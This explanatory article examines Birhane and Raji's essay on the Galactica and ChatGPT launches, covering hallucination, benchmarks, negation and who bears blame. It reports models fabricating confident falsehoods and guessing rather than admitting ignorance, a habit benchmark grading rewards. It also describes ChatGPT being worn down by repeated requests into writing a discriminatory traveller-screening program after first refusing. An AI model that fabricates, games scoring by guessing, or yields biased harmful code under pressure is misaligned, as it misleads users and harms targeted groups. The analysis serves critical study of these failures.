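# Birhane and Raji's "ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap"

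## The essay and the two launches it answered

"ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap" is a short opinion essay by Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji. WIRED published it on 9 December 2022, shortly after the public release of two large language models, Meta's Galactica, which was designed for scientific writing, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Birhane and Raji argue that hype about the models' abilities distracts from the harm they cause, and that the people who build them must answer for that harm. In an overview also titled *ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap*, the Mozilla Foundation summarizes the essay's central point by saying that the failures "are the result of their builders' choices".

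Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, had shown with Vinay Prabhu in 2020 that widely used image datasets contained racist and misogynistic labels. MIT then withdrew one of the datasets. Raji, a Nigerian-Canadian computer scientist, had found with Joy Buolamwini that commercial facial recognition was much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for white men. The Mozilla Foundation's *Deb Raji* profile page lists the essay under "AI fairness, accountability, and transparency", a field often called AI ethics.

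The phrase "progress trap" appears in the headline but not in the body of the essay, and Birhane and Raji don't define it. An Alabama newspaper used it in 1975, over a story about Brazil's choice between economic growth and ecological health, and the writer Ronald Wright took it up in *A Short History of Progress* (2004). In a passage that Queen's University's *Biogeochemistry and Global Change* (2008) reprints for students, Wright gives the example of a village built on good land beside a river, which is a good idea until the village becomes a city and paves the land over. His traps develop slowly and affect whole civilisations, and nobody in particular sets them. Birhane and Raji write about present harm and named companies, so Wright's sense of the phrase fits their essay only loosely, and the headline can mislead.

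### How a language model comes to write falsehoods

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or a missing one. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some opening text, a chatbot's model computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the program until its probabilities resemble those of the training text. Nothing in this procedure compares a sentence with the facts, so a false statement in the right style can get as high a probability as a true one and read just as fluently. Researchers usually call the result hallucination, though fabrication is a plainer word.

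Cleaner training text does not cure this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on the errors of a newly trained model by relating two tasks, writing valid statements and sorting valid statements from false ones. Take a pile of plausible statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random falsehoods. Let V be the set of all valid statements and E the set of all false ones, and use the model as a sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

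rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it sorts as valid and their true share of the training text. For many facts the last two terms are small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and ordinary training tends to keep δ low. A model that sorts wrongly one time in ten will therefore write falsehoods about one time in five, or more often. Where facts follow no pattern, sorting mistakes are unavoidable. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even though every line it learned from was correct.

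A program can escape the bound by always answering "I don't know", which avoids false statements but makes the program useless. Companies also refine their models after the first round of training, and Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the fabrication that survives this refinement. Most benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items developers use to compare models, give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than a model gets for admitting it doesn't know.

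### Galactica

Meta had tried to fix the problem with cleaner training text three years before that proof. Most developers trained their models on uncurated web text. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) asked whether a small, carefully chosen corpus could do better. Their corpus contained 106 billion tokens, 83 per cent from 48 million scientific papers and most of the rest from code and reference works. They trained five versions of the model, the largest with 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and went through the whole corpus a little over four times.

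Galactica did well on several tests. Given the name of an equation, it produced the right formula 68.2 per cent of the time, against 49.0 per cent for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. On a standard set of mathematics problems it scored 20.4 per cent, against 8.8 for PaLM, a Google model more than four times its size. Taylor and colleagues concluded from such figures that language models could become "a new interface for science", replace search engines, and write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on their own. Meta opened a public demo on 15 November 2022. According to the launch announcement, which The Next Web reproduces, Galactica "can summarize academic literature, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles" and more.

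Meta had already tested the model for harmful output. The Galactica paper has a section on toxicity and bias, whose main finding is that Galactica is "significantly less biased and toxic than existing language models". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, referred a critic to that section during the launch week. The finding is accurate within its scope, but it was nearly useless for predicting what the public would get from the model.

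*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) describes a test for stereotypes made up of 1,508 pairs of sentences written by crowdworkers in the United States. One sentence in each pair is about a historically disadvantaged group, and the other changes only the words that identify the group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the more stereotyped sentence as more probable, so 50 means no lean either way. Galactica scored 60.5, GPT-3 67.2 and OPT, an earlier general-purpose model from Meta, 69.5. Galactica did better than the other two overall but still leaned towards the stereotype in roughly 910 pairs. On sexual orientation it scored 77.4, slightly worse than GPT-3, and on age it was the worst of the three. The test also doesn't examine any text the model writes. A later survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), lists as a limitation that short, isolated sentence pairs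 cannot register bias that builds up over a longer text.

The toxicity test did have the model write text, but only about one sentence (20 tokens) at a time. Taylor and colleagues drew 5,000 openings from a standard collection, had each model continue every opening 25 times, and used an automatic classifier to estimate how likely each continuation was to be toxic. Galactica's toxicity rates were well below those of the other models. But the classifier rates offensiveness rather than truth, so it would not flag bad medical advice that was politely worded.

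The last test, TruthfulQA, measures truthfulness with 817 questions about things that many people get wrong. In the version that Meta used, the model picks one answer from a list. Galactica again scored highest, picking the true answer 26 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for OPT and 19 per cent for another open model, BLOOM. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a paper on the language model Gopher, puts random guessing on this version at 22.6 per cent, so Galactica beat chance by about three and a half points and the other two models were below chance. (Scores run higher on a different task, in which models answer the same questions in their own words. *TruthfulQA* (2021) reports 58 per cent on that task for the best model of its day and 94 per cent for people.) Taylor and colleagues called absolute performance low, and observed that since their corpus was curated, bad data could not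 be the whole explanation. Among the tasks for future work they listed a way of verifying that output is correct and factual, which they called "critical for production applications".

Meta withdrew the demo on 17 November, two days after the launch, following an outcry over fabricated science, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). The most notorious outputs came from the writer at The Next Web, who got the demo to produce research papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass, of antisemitism and of suicide, along with an encyclopedia entry on the benefits of being white. The glass paper's rationale was that the reader needed a daily allotment of "dietary silicon". The computer scientist Willie Agnew found that the demo returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", as Vice reported in *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and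 Terrible*. The likely cause was an automatic filter that blocked queries by topic, which would explain why a query about a disease could fail while a request for racist pseudo-history went through.

The writer had set out to provoke these texts, and a defender of Galactica could fairly reply that almost any writing tool will produce rubbish if asked for it. Less dramatic tests are harder to dismiss. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked about subjects he knew and judged every answer wrong or biased, though authoritative in tone. According to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*, one answer credited a real researcher at Meta with an invented paper and code repository. Researchers writing in The Conversation asked about technical concepts from their fields, which was the use Meta had advertised, and got the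 right buzzwords with the wrong details, such as the features of one algorithm attached to another. Experts found faults easily, but none of the testers counted failures over a fixed set of requests, so how often the demo went wrong is unknown.

Galactica invents references because it generates citations token by token, as it does all its text, writing out a title and an author's name. Taylor and colleagues also tried coded identifiers in place of titles. They kept titles because these gave more accurate citations overall, though they noted that titles also led to more fabrication in the smaller models. On the model's Hugging Face page, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, Meta warns that the model can still fabricate despite its high-quality academic corpus, especially about little-cited concepts, which appear rarely in the training text.

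The published tests gave no sign of the crushed-glass paper partly because they ranked models against each other. The ranking would be the same whether every model would write such a paper on request or none would. More important, none of the tests resembled how people used the demo. Visitors typed a topic and received a whole article, whereas the tests consisted of choosing between two ready-made sentences, choosing an answer from a list, and finishing a sentence. To find out whether Galactica would argue for eating glass in the format of a scientific paper, somebody had to ask it to, which would have taken an afternoon, but the section on toxicity and bias reports no such attempt.

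Meta could point out that the demo was a free research demo, not a production application, and that every output carried a warning that language models are prone to hallucinate. That is a real defence, but the launch announcement weakens it by saying the model could summarise the literature, since a reader who needs a summary cannot check it. After withdrawing the demo, Meta described it as paused and left the models available to researchers.

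### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days later, on 30 November 2022, and it passed a million users in less than a week (Timcke, 2023, *Generative Language Models and Social Progress*). Its training included a further stage that Galactica's lacked. People wrote example conversations, and others ranked alternative replies. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second program to score replies, then trained the chatbot to favour replies with high scores. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) credited this method with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful output. The post gave the example of a prompt saying that Columbus came to the United States in 2015, which an older, related model answered as if it were true, while ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506.

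The same post openly lists ChatGPT's faults. It says the model "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and OpenAI gave three reasons this was hard to fix. The scoring stage had no source of truth to draw on. Training the model to be cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Human demonstrators wrote answers from their own knowledge, which taught the model to answer even where it had no basis for an answer. The model might also say it didn't know an answer, then reply correctly when the question was slightly reworded. It guessed what ambiguous requests meant when it should have asked, and it sometimes followed harmful instructions or showed bias. OpenAI gave no error rate for any of these faults, so a reader in December 2022 could not tell from the post whether ChatGPT got one answer in a hundred wrong or one in three.

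### The argument of the essay

Birhane and Raji begin with the hype. Enthusiasts had called the new models extraordinary, and some saw a resemblance to consciousness. The essay treats such talk as little more than a distraction from the people the models hurt in ordinary use. It asserts this effect without measuring it, and the two launches offer mixed evidence. Extravagant promises helped draw expert criticism of Galactica within hours, but ChatGPT's published faults did not visibly slow its spread.

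Birhane and Raji's next claim, that the failures were already known, is better supported. They cite, among other things, earlier studies of how badly language models handle the word "not". The companies' own documents also support the claim. Meta's researchers already had the TruthfulQA result, and OpenAI listed fabrication first among ChatGPT's limitations on the day of release. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in AI Business, called Galactica's behaviour "entirely predictable". Much of the essay's moral case depends on this point, because a company that releases a product with a known fault has made a choice and can be asked to defend it.

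The essay then argues that a model's makers and admirers praise the model for impressive results, overlooking the people who designed it, but blame its failures on society or the training data, even though people chose that data. That excuse is hard to make for Galactica, because its paper's main selling point was the hand-picked training corpus.

Birhane and Raji also object to who does the testing. Academics and journalists found Galactica's faults in their own time, and OpenAI asked ChatGPT users to report problems and ran a contest to encourage them. They argue that this shifts some of the work of development onto outsiders, many of them from the groups most harmed by the failures.

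Finally, the essay argues that a product should not be widely released if it fails the people most at risk, however well it serves everyone else. By this standard, the overall stereotype score of 60.5 that Meta reported for Galactica, which was lower than its competitors' scores, would matter far less than the 77.4 on sexual orientation. But any system with many users will sometimes fail a vulnerable person, so a rule that tolerated no failure would keep every chatbot and most search engines off the market. Birhane and Raji do not say how often or how badly a product may fail before it should be withheld.

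## The technical failures the essay cites, and where they stand in 2026

Birhane and Raji cite several technical findings, most of them from before 2022, to support their claim that the failures were already known. They discuss negation in the most detail, relying mainly on an experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and later built into its search engine.

### Ettinger's test of negation

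Google trained BERT to guess hidden words in sentences. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, put the hidden word at the end of short sentences such as "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...", and compared the probabilities BERT gave to two candidates, here "bird" and "tree". The true completion is "bird" in the affirmative sentence and "tree" in the negative one. Ettinger tested eighteen nouns on two versions of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters. Both versions gave the true word the higher probability in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negative ones.

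Birhane and Raji report these percentages correctly, but they describe the test as one in which the model completes the sentence freely, and say it gave exactly the same responses in both cases. Ettinger did list BERT's free completions, which overlapped but weren't identical. For "A robin is a ...", the larger version's five most likely words were bird, robin, person, hunter and pigeon. For "A robin is not a ...", they were robin, bird, penguin, man and fly, and the last three make true sentences. Ettinger didn't score the free completions of negative sentences, since almost any noun makes them true.

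The essay also leaves out a result showing that BERT's failure with negation clearly depended on the kind of sentence. Ettinger added 16 items from a later psychology experiment, some of them in wording people might really use, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ...", with "difficult" and "easy" as the candidates. On the natural negated sentences, the smaller BERT chose correctly 87.5 per cent of the time and the larger one 100 per cent. On stilted ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ...", both fell back to zero. The set is too small for the exact percentages to mean much.

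This result is weaker evidence that BERT understands negation than it seems. Ettinger explains that sentences like the one about smokers are probably common in the training text, so the model could get them right because it had seen similar ones. The word "not" is often little help in predicting the next word, so training on prediction may do little to teach a model what "not" means. If Ettinger is right, the omitted result corrects the essay's figure of 0 per cent but supports its deeper point that BERT had learned patterns of wording.

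### Google's seizure advice

Birhane and Raji connect the experiment to a real danger. Someone who searched Google for how to handle a seizure got advice to hold the person down and put something in their mouth, the opposite of what a doctor would say. According to press reports in 2021, the advice came from a hospital's web page that listed both actions as things not to do. Google's featured snippet, the box of extracted text above the search results, had left out the "do not" heading.

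BERT may have helped to choose the passage, since Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, said that the company applied it to "both ranking and featured snippets", according to The Express Tribune's *Google search gets smarter so queries don't have to*. But Birhane and Raji inferred that BERT's trouble with "not" caused the error, and neither Nayak's statement nor the accounts of the error show that it did. A simpler explanation is that software copied the items from a list without the heading, which would reverse the advice however well any model understands negation. Google later announced two improvements to its snippets, but Nayak acknowledged that neither would have helped with the seizure case, as TechYes reports.

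The snippet is good evidence that search can give dangerous advice, but weak evidence about negation. Lost context remains a problem in Google's newer AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above the results. In January 2026, Google removed them for certain searches about liver tests. According to Android Authority (2026), The Guardian had found that they gave oversimplified ranges for test results without context such as age, sex or ethnicity. Google removed the summaries only for the flagged phrases and kept them for other health searches.

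### Whether larger models handle negation better

Birhane and Raji also claim that negation is one of the rare linguistic skills that do not improve as models grow. They had some support for this. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, gave an award to a set of negated multiple-choice questions. Wei, Kim and colleagues then tested four sizes of Google's PaLM on those questions in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), which first appeared a month before the essay. The percentages below come from the paper's 2023 revision, which Birhane and Raji could not have seen. Guessing would score 50%.

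| PaLM's accuracy on negated questions (%) | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Writing out its reasoning, after one worked example | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |

When PaLM answered directly, accuracy fell sharply at 62 billion parameters and then partly recovered, which is the U shape in the paper's title. The largest model still did worse than guessing and slightly worse than the smallest. These results support Birhane and Raji's argument, but the results for written reasoning do not, because there the largest model did far better than any of the others.

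Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, explained how a model can get worse at negation as it gets better at everything else. They separated two skills, answering the plain question and noticing the "not". Let p be the chance that a model answers the plain question correctly and n the chance that it takes account of the negation. With two answers to choose from, and in simplified form,

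accuracy on negated questions = n × p + (1 − n) × (1 − p)

As long as n is below one half, a rise in p lowers the total score. A model that always ignores "not" scores 40 per cent if it can answer 60 per cent of the plain questions correctly, but only 10 per cent if it can answer 90 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on plain questions rose steadily with model size, while sensitivity to negation stayed low and then climbed steeply. Better prompts and further training made the climb start at a smaller size. Larger models did worse in three of the four model families tested when they answered directly, but better in all four when given worked examples of reasoning.

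In the newest large test, larger models handled negation better but still failed often. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions from six benchmarks and inserted a negation, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that answers "Madrid" to the plain question should name some other city in answer to the negated one. They asked the two questions separately and counted how many of a model's originally correct answers changed. For Google's Gemma 3, the share rose from 39.1 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 47.4 at 12 billion and 62.6 at 27 billion. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed 48.0 per cent of its answers and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 changed 60.3 per cent, so Claude repeated an answer the question had ruled out about two times in five.

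These questions are so odd that a person asked what is not the capital of Spain might assume a slip of the tongue and say "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues had a model check every question for grammar, ambiguity and the scope of the negation, and discarded 17 per cent as a result. Three of them also checked a sample by hand. But they told the model not to reject questions for being unnatural, and they give no figures for how people answer. Some of the repeated answers may therefore be sensible responses to a strange request.

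Measurements inside the 12-billion-parameter Gemma suggest that the failures also reflect a real weakness in the model. One component of the model draws on the words that point to the original answer, such as "Spain". When Gemma handled a negated question correctly, the weight this component gave to those words fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent. When Gemma repeated its original answer, the weight fell only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent. The negation reduced the weight in both cases, but in the failures it did not reduce it enough to change the answer.

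Yoon and colleagues don't state whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason in writing before they answered, and the PaLM figures show how much that can matter. In another study, *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles made of rules such as "b is true if c is not true, c is true if d is not true, d is true if b is not true". If b is true, then c must be false, which makes d true and b false. Assuming that b is false also leads to a contradiction. Logicians have several conventions for such loops, and each prompt named the one to apply. Claude Sonnet 5 and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved every puzzle in the main test, which used a single level of complexity. Three smaller open models scored between 31 and 74 per cent, depending on the model and the convention. Claude Sonnet 5 can evidently follow a difficult negation when the task clearly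 depends on it, even though it missed many easy ones in the capital-city style.

A model can distinguish a negated sentence from a plain one and still answer wrongly, so wrong answers alone do not support Birhane and Raji's conclusion that BERT could not make this distinction. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ..." and compared two candidate answers. The models preferred the right answer only 45 to 58 per cent of the time, but adding the negation shifted the probabilities towards it in more than 95 per cent of cases. Components late in the computation then raised the probability of the familiar association again. When Zhou and colleagues disabled these components, accuracy rose to between 64 and 69 per cent.

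The claim about size was fair for direct answers in 2022. It is now wrong as a general statement, although short answers to negated questions remain unreliable. The persistence of this fault supports Birhane and Raji in a different way, because the fault is hard to call inevitable if a university group can remove most of it with little training. Yoon and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on about 15,000 pairs of questions from one benchmark. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58 to 97 per cent on that benchmark and from 47 to 85 per cent on the other five, with little loss of general ability.

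### Fabrication

On fabrication, Birhane and Raji write that the creators of such models admit to difficulty with responses that "do not accurately reflect the contents of authoritative external sources". The quotation comes from *LaMDA*, a 2022 paper by Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues about a Google chatbot, but a reader could easily take it for an admission by Meta or OpenAI because the next sentence gives examples from Galactica and ChatGPT. After Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA to look things up with a search tool, known sources supported 73.2 per cent of its responses that made claims about the outside world. The roughly one quarter without support were not necessarily false, nor were the rest necessarily true, since sources can be wrong. The loose attribution barely weakens the argument, since OpenAI made much the same admission about ChatGPT on the day of its release.

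Birhane and Raji also cite a text that someone asked ChatGPT to write about adding crushed porcelain to breast milk. Their example from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is stronger because people there wanted working code. On 5 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, the site temporarily banned answers written with it. Its moderators said that too many of the answers looked right but were wrong, and that users could produce them faster than volunteers could check them. They gave no error rate, so the ban shows that the problem was serious on one site, but not how often ChatGPT was wrong.

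The testing firm Artificial Analysis now publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, based on a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The rate is calculated only from the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guessed instead of admitting ignorance. It is therefore not the share of all answers that are false. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

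The overall share of false answers is this rate multiplied by the share of questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest gives a false answer 5.9 per cent of the time. A model that answers 40 per cent correctly and guesses on 11 per cent of the rest does so 6.6 per cent of the time. (The percentages of correct answers are invented for illustration.) A model with a high rate may therefore give few false answers to easy questions but many to obscure ones. The test did not exist in 2022, so it can't show how far models have improved since ChatGPT's release. It does show that leading models differ more than tenfold in how readily they guess, which suggests that developers have considerable control over this kind of fabrication.

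### Rewording, memorised data and stereotypes

Birhane and Raji deal more briefly with three other faults. One is that a small change of wording can change a model's answer. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models, most of them open, simple questions about "probably", "might" and "must". Accuracy changed by up to 64 percentage points when only the phrasing of a negation changed, such as from "Is it incorrect that ...?" to "Is it not correct that ...?" Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary English accounts for some of this, because a question that begins "Is it not ..." often invites a yes. The strongest models can be much steadier. When Bao and colleagues reordered the rules of their puzzles without changing the logic, the three open models changed their answers in 54 to 67 per cent of cases,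 Claude Sonnet 5 in 1 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

Another fault is that models memorise personal information. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word, including one person's name, email address, telephone number and postal address. Larger models still memorise text verbatim. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. But a bestseller usually appears in many more copies across the web than a private address does, so this result is only weak evidence of how often large models expose private details.

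Thoppilan and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model like LaMDA might reflect stereotypes even if no single reply broke a safety rule, for example by rarely referring to women as chief executives in conversations about management. Hasan and colleagues looked for a related effect by varying the names in their logic questions, using men's and women's names from seven national or regional groups. The names had no bearing on the right answer, but responses changed with both gender and origin. This is evidence of unequal treatment, though it doesn't show that the models were relying on any particular stereotype.

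### What the models can now do

The essay is most out of date on capability. Birhane and Raji dismiss talk of extraordinary abilities as hype, and in December 2022 they had good reason to. Admirers claimed such models contained humanity's scientific knowledge, but Galactica had solved only a fifth of the problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from school competitions. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems, including long-open conjectures. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

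These results are also relevant to Birhane and Raji's claim that language models work like a trick mirror, learning the form of English without the abilities that would demonstrate real understanding. The best-known argument for this view is a 2020 thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which Weil (2023) retells in *You Are Not a Parrot*. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and begins to impersonate one of the speakers. It copes with small talk, but when the other speaker is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no useful reply, because it has never connected the words to sticks or bears.

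A new proof is hard to reconcile with the view that a model trained on text will fail whenever it meets something unfamiliar. The model cannot rely on a familiar answer, and a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow, however fluent it is. Bender and Koller's argument can still hold, because it concerns the link between words and the world, and a computer can check a proof without that link. New proofs are a bigger problem for Birhane and Raji, who treat failures such as BERT's as signs that understanding is missing. By the same reasoning, they have to count successes as evidence of understanding. It may still be true that no performance could ever demonstrate understanding, but then Ettinger's experiment is not evidence for that view either.

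None of this makes the hype of 2022 accurate. A proof is not evidence either way about whether a model is conscious, and Galactica could not do what its admirers said. Nor does it address the essay's main concern, which is what happens to people who rely on these systems in ordinary life. A patient who reads a misleading summary of a liver test is no better off because another model has settled a conjecture. The same company's models can also show both great ability and careless error at around the same time. A month after OpenAI posted its manuscripts, its public model GPT-6.2 Astra was still guessing at more than half of the factual questions it could not answer correctly.

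## Who is responsible for a model's failures, and who should test it

Developers evidently have some control over how readily a model guesses, and Birhane and Raji's argument about blame depends on this kind of control. They object that people credit the model for its successes but blame society or the data for its failures. Both explanations leave out the engineers, so nobody seems to be at fault, criticism looks groundless, and companies can dismiss it as hostility to progress. Birhane and Raji argue that companies do have control, and that "none of the models we are seeing now are inevitable".

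A comment from ChatGPT's first months shows how the blame moves to society. The Story Exchange quoted Maya Ackerman, who runs an AI songwriting company and teaches at Santa Clara University: "People say the AI is sexist, but it's the world that is sexist." Ackerman added that models only reflect our world, like a mirror. This is partly true. ChatGPT could produce sexist lyrics without anyone at OpenAI writing a sexist rule, because its training text already contained plenty of sexism.

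But the amount of prejudice that reached users depended on how well OpenAI had made ChatGPT refuse inappropriate requests, as well as on the prejudice in the training text. When a reporter for The Intercept (2022) asked ChatGPT for a program to pick out air travellers who posed a security risk, it sometimes refused, saying that such a program would be discriminatory. After repeated requests, the same model wrote one that raised a traveller's risk score for being Syrian, Iraqi, Afghan or North Korean.

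The essay's claim about praise is weaker. In its launch post, OpenAI credited ChatGPT's improvements to a training method, listed dozens of contributors by name, and attributed the chatbot's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers. The phrase "mythically autonomous" fits the way enthusiasts describe models better than it fits this post. But this hardly helps the companies, because a developer that takes credit for some design decisions cannot easily deny responsibility for the others.

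There is also a gap between control and blame. A builder may control the training and still be unable to foresee a particular output, or have no practical way to prevent it. Birhane and Raji say that different choices were entirely feasible, but they don't describe any. Ross Taylor, who led the Galactica project, later described one in an interview with Lambert, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. It concerned temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable token. If the model gives token i a probability pᵢ, then at temperature T

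chance of picking token i = pᵢ^(1/T) / (sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all tokens j)

Taylor's team chose a temperature of 0.7 for the public demo because the text came out better, although citations were less accurate. If the right continuation of a citation has a probability of 70 per cent and a wrong one 30 per cent, the model picks the right one practically every time at a temperature close to zero, but picks the wrong one about 23 per cent of the time at 0.7. Taylor didn't say how much less accurate the citations were, and the model would have invented some references at any setting. Still, the team's choice made a known fault worse, and that choice can't be blamed on society or the data.

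### Was it misuse?

One can also blame users for a model's failures. When Meta took the Galactica demo offline, Yann LeCun wrote that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". He also told Tristan Greene, who had obtained the crushed-glass paper for The Next Web, that it is the job of academics and journalists to avoid being fooled. This defence has some merit, since the paper deceived nobody when it was written. Greene had asked for it and knew it was nonsense.

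Such text can later appear in search results. In November 2023, people who searched Google for the health benefits of eating glass could get a featured snippet recommending it for weight loss, or another praising it as a source of silicon. According to Full Fact's *Google snippets falsely claimed eating glass has health benefits* (2023), both came from Emergent Mind, a website that collected examples of ChatGPT's output, including mistakes. Its creator, Matt Mazur, said an early version of ChatGPT had written the passages when someone asked it to lie. Full Fact could not verify his account, and by then ChatGPT refused the same prompts.

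If Mazur was right, the request was even more openly dishonest than Greene's, and a year later the resulting text appeared as an answer without the request. This is a problem for LeCun's defence, but a limited one. Few people search for the benefits of eating glass, Full Fact reported no injuries, and it was Google's software that promoted the text. A second snippet from the same site is less dramatic but stronger evidence, because it answered an ordinary search. Someone who looked for an African country beginning with K was told that there was none, although Kenya is one.

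The essay's example of crushed porcelain in breast milk also seems to have come from a loaded request. In Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, the psychologist Gary Marcus explained that chatbots may give such an answer if you ask them why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk. The answer he quoted differs from the essay's wording, so the exact prompt behind Birhane and Raji's version is uncertain. They don't mention a prompt, so a reader could suppose that ChatGPT volunteered the advice.

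Even so, it is wrong to call the porcelain question "misuse", because a worried parent who had read something foolish online might ask it sincerely and would need to hear that the premise was false. OpenAI's launch post said that ChatGPT could "challenge incorrect premises", so by the company's own description the porcelain answer was a malfunction. No sincere user would tell the model to lie, however, so a person who does carries more of the blame. The builder still carries some if the text is dangerous and refusing would have been easy.

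### Replies from Meta and from Andrew Ng

Taylor has been franker than LeCun. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces, Taylor wrote that an overstretched team of eight had released a demo "without checks". The demo used a base model, meaning one without the further training that ChatGPT had. The team had known what critics might say but "lost sight of the obvious". One aim of the demo had been to learn what scientists would ask a language model. Taylor complained that journalists had asked about other things, but conceded that the team should have known better.

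Taylor was less contrite with Lambert, calling the criticism "obviously overblown" and saying that some of the people who prompted the demo were malicious. But Taylor also said that the team had probably taken much more risk than it should have, because it wanted to be first and a demo would bring in prompts quickly. These statements support Birhane and Raji on the main point, since Meta's researchers knew of the risk and accepted it to gain speed, and the public supplied the data.

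Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project, released without fanfare, and that people had wrongly treated it as a product for writing their papers. This is hard to reconcile with Taylor's account that the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor that many scientists use, to build Galactica into it as a "co-pilot for writing papers". Pineau conceded that Meta had probably misjudged expectations and should have published a guide to responsible use.

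When Meta released its next model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to apply for access. When asked why, LeCun said people had thrown "vitriol at our face" after Galactica. His complaint has some merit, since ChatGPT also made things up but nobody forced it offline. Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, suspected that widespread distrust of Meta explained part of the hostility. Taylor agreed about Meta's reputation, and thought the chat format explained much of ChatGPT's success. Critics may well have judged Meta more harshly than OpenAI, but that doesn't affect whether the Galactica demo was ready.

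In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Ng proposed weighing likely benefit against likely harm before a release, perhaps through trials with limited access. Outsiders could check that the product was useful while its makers looked for ways to reduce the harm and wrote down what they found. Llama's application form was a crude attempt at limited access, and it failed within about a week, when somebody posted a link to the model's files on the message board 4chan. Limited access is much easier to enforce when the model stays on the company's own computers, as ChatGPT did.

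### Testing by the public

On 4 December 2022, four days after ChatGPT's release, Steven Piantadosi, who studies language and computation at the University of California, Berkeley, posted several programs that ChatGPT had written. One prompt asked for a Python function to judge whether someone would be a good scientist, based on a description of their race and gender. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reports that the program approved only white men. Another program, meant to decide who should be tortured, selected people from North Korea, Syria and Iran.

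The prompt about scientists is also loaded. Any program that uses race and gender to judge scientists will discriminate, so ChatGPT could only behave well by refusing or by ignoring the information. But Piantadosi did not say which people to prefer, and ChatGPT supplied the preference. The posts don't show how often it would have done so, since its answers varied between attempts.

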